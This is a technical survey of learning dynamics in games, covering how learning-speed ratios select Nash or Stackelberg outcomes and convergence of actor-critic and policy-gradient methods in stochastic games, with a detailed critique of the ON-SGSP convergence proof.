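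A quadratic game from Ratto, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium*, shows the difference in numbers. The leader chooses x, the follower chooses y, and their costs are

f₁ = x²/2 + 2xy

f₂ = (y − 2x + 1.5)²/2

The follower's best reply is y = 2x − 1.5. If the leader treats y as fixed, the slope of its cost is x + 2y. On the reply line, this slope is zero at x = 0.6 and y = −0.3, which is the Nash equilibrium, and the leader's cost there is −0.18. If the leader accounts for the follower's reply, its cost is 4.5x² − 3x, which is lowest at x = 1/3. At that point, y is about −0.83 and the leader's cost is −0.5. The follower's cost is zero at both points.

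Learning slowly does not by itself make a player a Stackelberg leader. Under gradient play with a slow x and a fast y, the slow player follows

dx/dt = −∂f₁/∂x, evaluated at y = s(x)

In this game that is dx/dt = 3 − 5x, which leads to the Nash equilibrium at 0.6. A leader would follow the total derivative, which also counts the effect of x on the reply:

dx/dt = −[∂f₁/∂x + s′(x) ∂f₁/∂y]

This gives dx/dt = 3 − 9x and leads to 1/3. Plain gradient play cannot find Stackelberg equilibria in general, because they depend on features of the costs that its updates don't use. If we add y to f₁, neither player's gradient update changes, so the Nash equilibrium doesn't move. But the Stackelberg leader now chooses x = 1/9, since a lower x also lowers y.

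Ratto and colleagues found that players can reach either equilibrium with the same learning rule, extremum seeking, depending only on how they scale its parameters. Each player makes its choice oscillate slightly and estimates the slope of its cost from the resulting changes in the cost it measures. If the leader oscillates too quickly for the follower to react, the leader measures the slope with y held fixed, and the players approach the Nash equilibrium. If the follower adapts within each oscillation, the leader's measured cost includes the effect of the follower's reactions, so the leader descends the total derivative without knowing anything about the follower's costs.

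In both the Nash and Stackelberg simulations of the quadratic game, the leader oscillated at 10 radians per second, but the parameter that sets the follower's adaptation rate was 0.05 in the Nash run and 50 in the Stackelberg run. The proof requires four well-separated timescales, which from slowest to fastest are the leader's adaptation, the leader's oscillation, the follower's adaptation and the follower's oscillation. The follower's oscillation frequency must grow like an exponential of an exponential as the permitted error shrinks. Much less separation was enough in the simulations, where neighboring timescales were between 5 and 500 times apart.

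Ratto and colleagues also simulated a game in which two countries fish from a shared stock of 1.259. The game violates some of the theorem's assumptions, but the players still came close to the Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium, depending on the scaling. At the Nash equilibrium, the leader takes 0.3 and the follower 0.9. At the Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader takes about 1.19 and leaves the follower 0.02.

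### Finite speed ratios in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, a slow player that follows only its own partial gradient does become a Stackelberg leader. Suppose the slow player chooses x to minimize f(x, y) and the fast player chooses y to maximize it. At the fast player's best reply, ∂f/∂y is zero, so the extra term in the total derivative of f with respect to x vanishes, leaving only the partial derivative. For the same reason, W rises along the slow player's path in the convergence proof for zero-sum games.

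Jin and coauthors (2020) showed that as the speed ratio goes to infinity, the stable rest points of gradient play in zero-sum games become exactly the strict local Stackelberg equilibria. Fiez and Ratliff (2021), in *Local Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent Ascent with Finite Timescale Separation*, studied finite ratios that a learner could use in practice.

The case in which each player chooses one number shows the main effect. At a rest point, let A be the second derivative of f in x, let −B be its second derivative in y, and let c be the mixed derivative. If y learns k times as fast as x, then near the rest point

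dx/dt = −Ax − cy

dy/dt = k(cx − By)

The point is asymptotically stable when AB + c² > 0 and A + kB > 0, by the trace and determinant test. It is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium, with x as the leader, when B > 0 and A + c²/B > 0. These two conditions imply AB + c² > 0, so every such equilibrium is stable once k exceeds −A/B. If A is also positive, the point is a Nash equilibrium as well and is stable at every ratio.

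The function f = −x² − 2xy − y²/2, which has A = −2 and B = 1, is the part of an example by Fiez and Ratliff that determines the example's stability. At equal speeds, x moves away from the origin faster than y can bring it back, so the players leave the Stackelberg equilibrium. They converge to it if y learns more than twice as fast as x. The game with the non-Nash attractor from earlier is equivalent to f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y², which has A = −1 and B = 2. That attractor is stable when y learns more than half as fast as x, which is why it loses its stability once player 1 learns at least twice as fast as player 2.

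A higher speed ratio can also remove unwanted attractors. For f = x² + 2xy + y²/2, A = 2 and B = −1, so the origin is the fast player's worst reply to x = 0. The origin still attracts play when k is below 2, because the slow player's adjustments keep the fast player there. When k is above 2, the fast player moves away from it. Fiez and Ratliff use a game containing this one to show that gradient play at equal speeds can converge to a point that is neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg equilibrium.

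They proved that the same pattern holds when each player chooses any number of variables. When the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the fast player's choice is invertible at a rest point, the point is stable at all ratios above some finite k* if and only if it is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium. If the second derivatives of f along the fast player's reply also form an invertible matrix, a rest point that is not such an equilibrium is unstable at all ratios above some finite value.

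To find k*, Fiez and Ratliff used a guard map, a function of k that equals zero when an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis. They built it from the sums of pairs of eigenvalues. At a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium, no eigenvalue can be zero for positive k, so stability can change only when a pair ±iω appears, which sums to zero. Finding the last such k is an ordinary eigenvalue problem for a matrix of second derivatives, which a computer can solve exactly.

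The exact value of k* matters because a needlessly large ratio slows learning. The fast player's eigenvalues grow in proportion to k, so both players' step sizes must shrink to keep the fast player from overshooting. But k* depends on second derivatives at the equilibrium, which players do not know before they reach it. The guarantee is also local. *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez et al., 2021) proves almost sure convergence from any starting point for certain classes of games, using the difference in speeds to construct a potential function.

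*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) applies the theory to generative adversarial networks trained with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. Under common assumptions about these networks, the equilibrium is stable at every positive ratio of learning speeds, so the ratio affects only how fast training converges. In experiments on two standard image datasets, the ratio markedly affected performance, and the best ratio depended on the strength of the penalty.

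### Unequal speeds in general-sum games

Outside zero-sum games, the slow player's partial gradient is generally not the gradient of any objective it would minimize as a leader. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, applied the two-timescale theorem to gradient play and noted that the limit may still be a non-Nash attractor like the one described earlier.

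Chasnov and colleagues also observed that a stable Nash equilibrium can become unstable when one player slows down. This cannot happen at a differential Nash equilibrium if two players choose one number each, since changing the speed ratio changes neither the sign of the trace nor that of the determinant. A small example appears once player 1 chooses two numbers, u and w, while player 2 chooses y:

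f₁ = u²/2 + 2w² − (u + w)y

f₂ = y²/2 + (u − 7w)y

The origin is a strict Nash equilibrium. If player 2 learns k times as fast as player 1, the eigenvalues at the origin solve

λ³ + (5 + k)λ² + (4 − k)λ + k = 0

All three real parts are negative when (5 + k)(4 − k) > k, or k below about 3.6. The players converge at equal speeds but spiral away from the equilibrium if player 1 slows to a quarter of player 2's speed. Separating the speeds therefore makes a stable equilibrium unstable in this game, although it stabilizes play in Shapley's game.

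When a game has several stable equilibria, the speeds also help determine which one the players reach. Chasnov and colleagues simulated two players who each choose a position on a circle and want to be near a favorite spot but far from each other:

fᵢ = −αᵢ cos(θᵢ − φᵢ) + cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Player 1 prefers position 0, with weight α₁ = 1, and player 2 prefers π/8, with weight α₂ = 1.5. The game has two stable Nash equilibria, at (−1.063, 1.014) and (1.408, −0.325). Players who start at (π/3, π/3) reach the first if they learn at the same rate, but they reach the second if player 1's learning rate is 0.017 and player 2's is 0.171. With these unequal rates, player 2 quickly moves to its best reply to player 1's starting position, and player 1 then adjusts to that reply by moving toward the second equilibrium.

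A second simulation, in which four particles cross a circle while avoiding collisions, showed a similar effect. Each particle started with the route that would use the least fuel if the others were absent. The equilibrium they reached depended on which particle learned more slowly.

### When only the product of the step sizes matters

The ratio of the learning speeds affects stability under all these rules, but not under optimistic exponential weights, in which each player responds to a forecast of the other's strategy. Hadiji and Sachs proved that the stability of an equilibrium in a two-player game depends only on the product of the players' constant step sizes. In general-sum games too, a threshold for this product separates stability from instability, and only the case where the product equals the threshold is left undecided.

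A change of units explains this near a fully mixed equilibrium. Each player's update is proportional to their own step size and to the other player's displacement from equilibrium, and does not depend on their own displacement. If we measure Row's displacement in units √(ηₓ/ηᵧ) times as large, where ηₓ and ηᵧ are the step sizes of Row and Column, both players have the same effective step size, √(ηₓηᵧ). Smooth best response dynamics, however, contain the term −π, which pulls each player back at that player's own speed, so no change of units can remove the speed ratio.

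In matching pennies, the linearized rule is

x ← x + ηₓ(2y − y′)

y ← y − ηᵧ(2x − x′)

where x′ and y′ are the displacements one round earlier. Setting the size of the largest eigenvalue to 1 gives a threshold of 1/3 for the product. Step sizes of 3 and 0.1 are therefore stable near equilibrium despite a ratio of 30, while step sizes of 0.6 and 0.6 are not. The condition for convergence from any interior start, a product of at most 1/6, is stricter by a factor of two in this game. Simulations by Hadiji and Sachs also showed that their global condition is not tight.

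This result assumes constant steps and exact expected payoffs, so it does not conflict with Borkar's theorem, where steps shrink and their ratio must go to zero to control noisy estimates. The result means that if one player slows down under optimistic exponential weights, the other can speed up by the same factor without losing stability.

### Who would choose to be slow?

If players choose their own learning speeds, the speed ratio becomes part of the game. In a later version of *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues suggest that the slower learner generally ends up with a lower cost, because it acts like a Stackelberg leader while the faster one adapts.

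Their game on the circle does not support this. Putting the two equilibria into the cost functions gives costs of about −0.97 for player 1 and −1.70 for player 2 at the first, and about −0.32 and −1.29 at the second. Both players do better at the first equilibrium, which they reach from (π/3, π/3) when they learn at equal speeds. If player 1 learns more slowly, they reach the second from the same start, and player 1's cost rises by about 0.65. From (−π/3, −π/3), slowing player 2 also takes them to the second equilibrium instead of the first, which leaves player 2 worse off.

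Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, found clearer evidence against learning slowly. They had two learning rules play a version of the battle of the sexes in which a player earns 1 for meeting at their favorite place, 0.1 for meeting at the other and nothing for failing to meet. One rule is multiplicative weights, a close relative of exponential weights. The other runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each action and divides the feedback among the copies, so it learns about half as fast when there are two actions. It has the stronger guarantee that, in the long run, the player could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

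Over 100 simulations of 1,000 rounds, the faster learner earned 0.70 per round on average and the slower one 0.36. When both used the same rule, each earned between 0.48 and 0.58. After Xu and colleagues raised the slower rule's learning rate to compensate, the averages in all pairings were between 0.52 and 0.56, so the speed difference probably explains most of the gap. Both players begin by choosing at random. The faster one soon settles on its favorite place, and the slower one, which has not yet formed a preference, adapts. So the fast learner commits first, whereas in the usual account the slow one does.

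The two accounts describe different stages of learning. A slow player is like a leader if it already holds a position that the other must adapt to, but if neither player has a position yet, the faster learner takes one first. Xu and colleagues note that the slow player might have done better if each player had started out strongly favoring its own preferred action.

Even a true leader may not benefit from leading. When the follower has a single best reply to every choice, a leader who anticipates that reply does at least as well as at any Nash equilibrium, since it could commit to its Nash strategy. In a zero-sum game, however, the leader never does better than it would as the follower. When a minimizer leads, its loss is the minimum over x of the maximum over y, which is never less than its loss when the maximizer leads. Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Zrnic and coauthors in which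 following is also an advantage outside zero-sum games. A classifier whose subjects adapt to it can become the follower by learning faster than they do.

Both players may want to lead, but only one can. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each sells 4 units and earns 16. A Stackelberg leader sells 6 and earns 18, while the follower sells 3 and earns 9. Each firm would therefore like the other to be the fast learner, but if both keep selling 6 units, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

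In Shapley's game, neither player has much reason to learn at a different speed from the other. At low temperature, players who learn at equal speeds cycle and each earn close to 1/2 on average, while a large enough speed difference would lead them to the Nash distribution, where each earns 1/3.

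## Learning in games with changing states

In the games so far, the players faced the same payoffs in every round. In many applications, what they do now also changes what they face next. A firm that cuts its price may gain customers for next month, and a robot's move changes which moves it can make afterward. A learner in such a game has to estimate how an action affects later rounds as well as its immediate payoff, and both depend on what the other players are learning.

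### Stochastic games and Bellman errors

Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In each round the game is in one of finitely many states, which all players can see. If the state is x and the joint action is a, player i receives the reward rᵢ(x, a), and the next state is y with probability p(y | x, a). Player i's policy πᵢ specifies a strategy for each state, and πᵢ(x, j) is the probability that player i chooses action j in state x.

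Player i's value function Vᵢ(x) is the expected sum of all future rewards from state x, where a reward t rounds ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. For fixed policies, the values solve a set of linear equations:

Vᵢ(x) = rᵢ(x, π) + γ Σ p(y | x, π) Vᵢ(y)

where the sum runs over the next states y. Now let player i choose action j in state x while the others follow their policies. The expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state is Qᵢ(x, j), and the Bellman error of the action is

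gᵢ(x, j) = Qᵢ(x, j) − Vᵢ(x)

If the values are correct, the Bellman error is the player's gain from choosing action j once and then returning to the policy. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if no action has a positive Bellman error for its player in any state. Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964 that every finite discounted stochastic game has such an equilibrium.

For example, suppose two players meet in a market that is open or closed. While it is open, they play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and if either defects, it closes. While it is closed, neither player can act or earn anything, and it reopens after each round with probability 1/2. With γ = 0.9, two players who always cooperate each have a value of 30 in the open state and about 24.5 in the closed one. Defecting once yields 5 + 0.9 × 24.5, or about 27.1, so its Bellman error is −2.9. Mutual cooperation is therefore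 an equilibrium, as it is whenever γ is at least 1/2. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

### Fast states, a fast critic and a slow actor

A state keeps jumping and never settles, so it may seem to rule out a limit ODE. But players who learn slowly visit the states many times before their policies change noticeably, so only the average update matters. Kerzreho (2025), in *Homogenization of Multi-Agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-State Markov Games*, made this precise. Let θ list everything the players have learned, let z be the record of one round (the state, the joint action and the next state), and let f(θ, z) be the update. If we divide every update by N and run N times as many rounds, then as N grows the path of θ converges in distribution to the solution of

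dθ/dt = Σ μ_θ(z) f(θ, z)

where μ_θ(z) is the long-run share of rounds with record z when the players stop learning at θ.

If each player in the market game cooperates with probability p, the market is open in a share 1/(3 − 2p²) of all rounds. This share is 1 at p = 1, about 0.72 at p = 0.9 and 1/3 at p = 0. Players who defect more see the open state less often, so they learn about it more slowly.

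The theorem requires updates and policies that vary smoothly with θ, and values that stay bounded. The states must also mix, meaning that after some fixed number of rounds the starting record has lost part of its influence, at a rate that holds for every θ. Q-learning with a softmax policy and some random exploration qualifies if every state can follow every other. The proof divides the run of N rounds into about N^0.6 blocks of N^0.4 rounds each. Within a block, θ hardly changes, but the states are visited often enough for their frequencies to approach μ_θ. The resulting error is of order N^(−1/5), or about 0.1 for N = 100,000, ignoring constants. Kerzreho proved this only for a finite stretch of time, so the ODE may be of little use for predicting where learning ends up unless it has attractors.

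The values are a second quantity that should move faster than the policies. In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates the values of the current policies, and the actor changes the policy in light of those estimates. The usual critic compares successive states. After a move from x to y with reward R, it computes

δᵢ = R + γVᵢ(y) − Vᵢ(x)

and adds aₙδᵢ to Vᵢ(x). If we freeze the policies and update all states equally often, the critic follows a linear ODE with the matrix γP − I, where P contains the transition probabilities. No eigenvalue of P is larger than 1 in size, so the eigenvalues of γP − I have real parts of at most −(1 − γ). The critic therefore has a unique, globally attracting rest point in every stochastic game, and this point varies smoothly with the policies.

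Borkar's two-timescale theorem requires this of a fast variable. Convergence is slower when the player is more patient. At γ = 0.9, the slowest part of the error decays like e^(−0.1t) and takes 46 units of fast time to fall to 1 percent of its initial size. The theorem leaves open the harder question of where the slow equation takes the policies.

### NashQ and its flawed lemma

An older approach computes equilibria directly instead of using an actor. In NashQ, which Hu and Wellman proposed in 1998, each player estimates every player's long-run payoff from each joint action in each state. After a move to state y, the player treats the estimates for y as an ordinary payoff table, computes a Nash equilibrium of that table, and uses the equilibrium payoffs as the values of y.

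Hu and Wellman's convergence proof depended on a lemma that this operation is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least the factor γ. Bowling showed in 2000 that the lemma is false. For example, suppose Column's estimates are 1 for going left and 1.01 for going right, whatever Row does, and Row's are 10 if Column goes left and 0 if Column goes right. Column goes right, so the state is worth 0 to Row. If Column's estimate for right falls to 0.99, Column goes left and the value to Row jumps to 10. If the operation were a contraction, that value would change by less than 0.02. Column's choice is unique in both cases, so a better rule for selecting among equilibria would not help.

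The lemma does hold under much stronger assumptions, for instance if every table the players meet while learning has a joint action that is best for everyone. Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning (2001) builds in such assumptions. A "friend" learner assumes the other players will help maximize its payoff, and a "foe" learner assumes they will try to minimize it.

Zinkevich and coauthors showed in 2006 that methods that learn only these long-run payoffs cannot find equilibria in some general-sum games. As in games without states, players who are indifferent between actions cannot tell from the payoffs alone how often to choose each. An actor-critic method stores the policy separately, which removes this particular obstacle.

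### ON-SGSP

Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Two-Timescale Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proposed an actor-critic algorithm called ON-SGSP. They state that in self-play it converges to a Nash equilibrium of any finite discounted general-sum stochastic game, provided that under every set of policies, play can eventually get from any state to any other. The market game fails this condition because the market never closes if the players always cooperate. The proofs are in a longer version, Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*. Games without states are a special case, and if the result is correct, it would go far beyond anything known for them.

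The algorithm starts from an optimization problem that Filar and Vrieze formulated for two players. Choose values and policies to minimize

f(V, π) = Σ [Vᵢ(x) − Σ πᵢ(x, j) Qᵢ(x, j)]

where the outer sum runs over all players and states and the inner one over player i's actions, subject to Qᵢ(x, j) ≤ Vᵢ(x) for every action. Under these constraints f is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In general-sum games f can have local minima above zero, so steepest descent may get stuck. Prasad and colleagues therefore designed a different descent direction.

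Every player observes all players' actions and rewards and keeps value estimates for everyone. In each round, player i computes δₖ for every player k and makes three updates for the current state x and its own action j:

Vₖ(x) ← Vₖ(x) + aₙδₖ, for every player k

ξᵢ(x, j) ← ξᵢ(x, j) + aₙ [Σ δₖ − ξᵢ(x, j)]

πᵢ(x, j) ← πᵢ(x, j) + bₙ √πᵢ(x, j) · |δᵢ| · sgn(ξᵢ(x, j))

A projection then restores valid probabilities. The function sgn gives the sign, +1 or −1, smoothed near zero to make it continuous. The first two updates are fast and the third is slow. Players use one another's rewards, so the rule is not uncoupled, and an impossibility theorem for uncoupled rules does not apply to it.

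The quantity ξᵢ(x, j) estimates the slope of −f with respect to πᵢ(x, j). By Lemma 7 of the longer version, this slope is the sum of all players' Bellman errors when player i chooses j. Write Gᵢ(x, j) for this sum. The policies should then follow

dπᵢ(x, j)/dt = √πᵢ(x, j) · |gᵢ(x, j)| · sgn(Gᵢ(x, j))

again with a projection. The size of each change depends on the player's own Bellman error, and its direction on everyone's.

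At a rest point, every action has either probability zero or a Bellman error of zero. If the point is not an equilibrium, some unused action must have a positive error. Prasad and colleagues state in Lemma 5 that such a point is unstable. Because the unused action's error stays positive near the point, they infer that the action's probability grows, which moves the players away. The reasoning is similar to that of the folk theorem for the replicator equation.

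### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a test

Lemma 5 uses the player's own Bellman error to determine the direction of the update, but by Lemma 7 the direction depends on the sum of all players' Bellman errors. The two directions can differ even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, treated as a stochastic game with one state. Prasad and colleagues do not discuss this example, but the calculation uses only their formulas.

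With one state, the discount factor cancels, and an action's Bellman error is its payoff minus the player's average payoff. Let Row cooperate with probability p and Column with probability q. If Row defects, the errors are

- p(1 + q) for Row,
- −p(4 − q) for Column,
- −p(3 − 2q) in total.

At mutual cooperation, a player who defects gains 2 and the other player loses 3. The defector's error is positive, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. But the two changes sum to −1, so the ODE lowers the probability of defecting. Near mutual cooperation, the probability u that a player defects follows roughly du/dt = −2√u. Two players who each defect 1 percent of the time stop defecting after about 0.1 units of time.

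The total is negative wherever p is positive, so the effect is not just local. Players who start by defecting 90 percent of the time stop defecting after about 2.5 units of time. (These times assume that the algorithm updates the probability of defecting and assigns the remaining probability to cooperation. Other projections change the times but not the direction.) Mutual cooperation is asymptotically stable and mutual defection, the game's only Nash equilibrium, is unstable, whereas the theorem requires the reverse.

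Each player earns 3 instead of 1, so they may accept this outcome. The sum of the Bellman errors measures how an action changes the players' total payoff, and ON-SGSP in effect trains each player to raise that total. This can be a sensible goal for a team, but it does not lead to Nash equilibria in general.

Using f as a guide also causes trouble. Once the critic has converged, Vᵢ(x) equals the average of Qᵢ(x, j) under player i's policy, so f is zero at every policy, equilibrium or not. Only equilibria also satisfy the constraints. Mutual cooperation violates them because the value of defecting exceeds Vᵢ by 2, but the descent direction does not take the constraints into account. Prasad and colleagues report experiments in which f falls toward zero for a version of the algorithm that is given the game's rules. Such a fall shows that the values have come to match the policies, but not that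 the policies are an equilibrium.

### Further gaps in the proof

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' values add up to zero and so do their Bellman errors. The sign in the policy ODE is then zero everywhere, so every policy is a rest point. If all estimates start at zero, even the noisy algorithm never changes a strategy, so in matching pennies a player who starts by always choosing heads will keep doing so.

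Prasad and colleagues saw part of this problem. In Remark 10, they note that a zero sign can create false rest points and suggest repeating an action whenever one occurs. They then assume that no such points remain. Repeating an action may work where zeros are isolated and accidental, but in a zero-sum game the sum stays at zero however often the players do so.

The last step of the proof uses the Kushner–Clark lemma in a form that lacks one of its conditions. In the full lemma, the iterates must keep returning to a compact part of the basin of attraction. In the longer paper's version, the iterates converge to a compact set of asymptotically stable equilibria whenever the ODE has one. This is false, for example, when an unstable cycle surrounds a stable rest point and learning starts outside the cycle. Even with the correct sign in Lemma 5, the proof would therefore not exclude endless cycling.

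According to Remark 11, the iterates could also in principle converge to an unstable rest point. In the experiments, the players regularly add a small constant to every probability to move away from such points, and the conference version mentions adding noise for the same purpose. This is a reasonable response, in the spirit of Pemantle's theorem, but it does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the unwanted point is stable, so the players return to it after each push.

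Another problem is that the policy update uses |δᵢ|, the size of a single random error, where the ODE has |gᵢ|, the size of the average error. The average of |δᵢ| is usually larger than |gᵢ|, so the difference does not average out to zero as noise would. The proof checks that the difference has finite variance, which is not enough.

Taking the sign from each player's own Bellman error would make the argument in Lemma 5 work and restore the claim that stable rest points are equilibria. It would not restore the claim that learning converges. Prasad and colleagues allow any power of πᵢ(x, j) from one half upward in place of the square root. With power 1, the repaired ODE for a game with one state is the replicator equation, whose solutions cycle in both matching pennies and Shapley's game.

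### The experiments with ON-SGSP

The first experiment used a two-player game with one state, taken from Hart and Mas-Colell:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

It has an equilibrium in which both players choose action 3, and another in which both mix actions 1 and 2 equally. Prasad and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times for 10,000 rounds, with these results:

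| Outcome | NashQ | Friend-Q | ON-SGSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed equilibrium** | 2% | 0% | 99% |
| **Both choose 3** | 3% | 60% | 1% |
| **No equilibrium** | 95% | 40% | 0% |

The players converged to the mixed equilibrium in 99 of 100 runs, but this is weaker support for ON-SGSP than it looks, because the policy ODE predicts a different outcome. The players' payoffs add up to 1 in every cell except (3, 3), where they add up to 2. Action 3 therefore never has a negative total Bellman error, and actions 1 and 2 never have a positive one. Under the ODE, the probability of action 3 cannot fall, so players who start with some chance of choosing it cannot converge to the mixed equilibrium.

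The early rounds may explain the difference. If the value estimates start at zero, the total errors are at first positive for every action, and the rule reinforces whichever action has just been rewarded. Action 3 is rewarded less often than the others at the start, so its probability may fall almost to zero before the critic's estimates become accurate. The program may also have differed from the published rule. Either way, the runs are not evidence for the theorem, because they did not follow its ODE.

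In the second experiment, two players on a 30 × 30 grid had to move close together. A state lists both positions, which gives 900² = 810,000 states. Each player could stay or step to a neighboring cell, with some chance of landing elsewhere, and the reward was 1 − e^d, where d is the distance between the players. ON-SGSP brought them within a 4 × 4 area after about 20 million rounds, or 25 per state. NashQ reached an 8 × 8 area after about 50 million and had not settled. Friend-Q took about 30,000 rounds to reach an 8 × 8 area in one corner but learned little about the rest of the grid. Running 50 million rounds took 42 minutes with ON-SGSP and nearly 50 hours with NashQ, because NashQ computes an equilibrium in every round.

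The game is impressively large for its time, but both players receive the same reward. Their Bellman errors are therefore equal, so the sum has the same sign as each error, and the flaw in Lemma 5 has no effect. The experiment shows that the rule can coordinate a team, but it does not test general-sum games, and closeness on the grid does not measure distance from equilibrium.

The step sizes printed for these grid experiments also reverse the order that the theory requires. After the first 1,000 rounds, the critic's step is 1/n and the actor's is n^−0.75, so the actor's step is 10 times the critic's at round 10,000, and the ratio keeps growing. Unless the two labels were swapped in print, the experiments tested a different algorithm from the one the theory covers.

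Prasad and colleagues reduced 810,000 states to 900 combinations by letting values and policies depend only on the horizontal and vertical distances between the players. Learning then settled within 200,000 rounds, or about five seconds, though the theory does not cover this shortcut. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) lists as a general weakness of reinforcement learning that it lacks global convergence guarantees when each state does not have its own table entry.

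### Zero-sum games: values on the slow timescale

Proofs that do work for restricted classes of games often reverse the roles and let the values move more slowly than the policies. If all values are nearly fixed, each state poses an ordinary game with the payoffs

rᵢ(x, a) + γ Σ p(y | x, a) Vᵢ(y)

and the results for games without states apply to it. The players solve these stage games quickly, and the values then move slowly toward the payoffs that the players obtain.

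In a two-player zero-sum game, this leads to a single answer because the contraction that fails for NashQ holds. The minimax value of a zero-sum table (what Row can guarantee against any play by Column) changes by at most the largest change in any cell. If the value estimates are off by at most e, the payoffs of the stage games are off by at most γe, and so are their minimax values. Shapley used this contraction in 1953 to prove that every such game has a unique value in each state.

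Suppose two players play matching pennies for stakes of 1, with γ = 1/2. If both choose heads, the game moves for one round to a bonus state, where Column pays Row another 1. If all values start at zero and each is repeatedly replaced with the minimax value of its stage game, Row's value in the main state goes 0, 0, 0.11, 0.16, 0.18, 0.19 and approaches 0.20. In equilibrium, both players choose heads about 45 percent of the time, because the bonus makes Column choose heads less often and Row has to do the same.

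Sayin and coauthors turned this into a learning rule in 2021. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) describes their rule, in which each player sees the state and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions. The player keeps an estimate qᵢ(x, j) for each of its own actions, plays a smoothed best response to these estimates, and updates the values on a slower timescale. The rule extends Leslie and Collins's individual Q-learning to games with states.

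The two players keep separate value estimates, so the stage games they respond to may not be exactly zero-sum while they learn. Sayin and coauthors constructed a Lyapunov function for nearly zero-sum games and used it to show that this deviation from zero-sum disappears. Play then converges to an equilibrium, up to an error due to smoothing. Their learning rule is so decentralized that the players need not know that the game is zero-sum, or even that they have an opponent.

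### Identical-interest games: three timescales

Donmez and colleagues extended the approach to games in which all players receive the same expected reward. Their rule has two critics and an actor:

- The fast critic learns qᵢ(x, j) from rewards and the current values of the next states, with steps of n^(−ρ).
- The actor moves the policy toward the action with the highest estimate, with steps of n^(−σ), where 1/2 < ρ < σ < 1. A share ε of the target policy is random exploration.
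- The slow critic moves Vᵢ(x) toward the average of qᵢ(x, j) under the policy, with steps of 1/n.

The fast critic divides its step by the probability of the chosen action, so rare actions learn as fast as common ones on average.

With probability 1, no player can in the long run gain more than

2ε · r_max/(1 − γ)²

by changing policy, where r_max is the largest expected reward in absolute value. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games and identical-interest games with any number of players. With ε = 0.002, γ = 0.8 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 0.1, compared with values of up to 5. In simulations with three states and three actions per player, the average gain fell below this level within 10 million rounds in both classes.

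Identical-interest games need a different argument from zero-sum games because their stage games can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the values do not contract toward a single answer. But because the players share a payoff, everybody's payoff rises when one player shifts toward a better action. Donmez and colleagues showed that errors can still lower the value estimates, but that the total of all falls after a given time goes to zero as that time increases. Since the estimates are also bounded, they must converge. The stage games then stop changing in the limit, and the actors converge as in ordinary fictitious play.

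This argument explains why the actor moves toward the best action rather than a smoothed best response. When the estimates are right, moving toward the best action never lowers the expected payoff, but moving toward a smoothed response can, because the player may give up some payoff for more randomness.

The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other state in a single round, whatever the players do, and many games do not meet this condition. For identical-interest games, the exponents must also satisfy σ ≥ 1.5ρ and ρ + σ > 1.5. This leaves a narrow range, which includes the values used in the simulations, ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.95.

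The same approach does not work for all general-sum games. With the values nearly fixed, the actors play general-sum stage games, which may be like Shapley's game, where the policies keep cycling. The slow critic would then track the average payoffs over the cycle, which are not equilibrium payoffs.

### Local convergence in general-sum games

In *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) studied which equilibria attract nearby learners in any stochastic game. Play comes in episodes that end with at least some fixed probability after each round. The players keep their policies fixed during an episode. After episode n, each player moves its policy along an estimate of the gradient of its own value, with a step proportional to n^(−p), and projects the result back to valid probabilities.

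A player who sees only rewards can estimate the gradient with Reinforce, which multiplies the episode's total reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken. Like the payoff estimates in games without states, this estimate is correct on average but varies widely when action probabilities are small, so the players again mix in a shrinking amount of random exploration.

If every state has a positive probability of being visited under all policies, the rest points of projected gradient play are exactly the Nash equilibria, as in games without states. A player's value is not a concave function of its policy, but whenever some change of policy would raise that value, the value also has a positive slope in some feasible direction. Gradient play therefore does not stop at points that are only locally best.

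Giannou and colleagues call an equilibrium π* stable if, at every other nearby set of policies π, the gradients v(π) satisfy

⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ < 0

which means that the combined update points partly back toward π*. They proved that players who start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired, if the steps are small enough. With Reinforce, this requires p > 2/3 and suitable exploration.

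No equilibrium in which a player randomizes can satisfy the condition. Such a player is indifferent between two actions in some state. If it alone shifts probability from one to the other, its value stays the same, so its gradient has no component along the shift and the product above is zero. The same argument rules out equilibria in which an unused action is as good as the one played. The theorem therefore covers only strict equilibria, which matches the theory of regularized learning in games without states.

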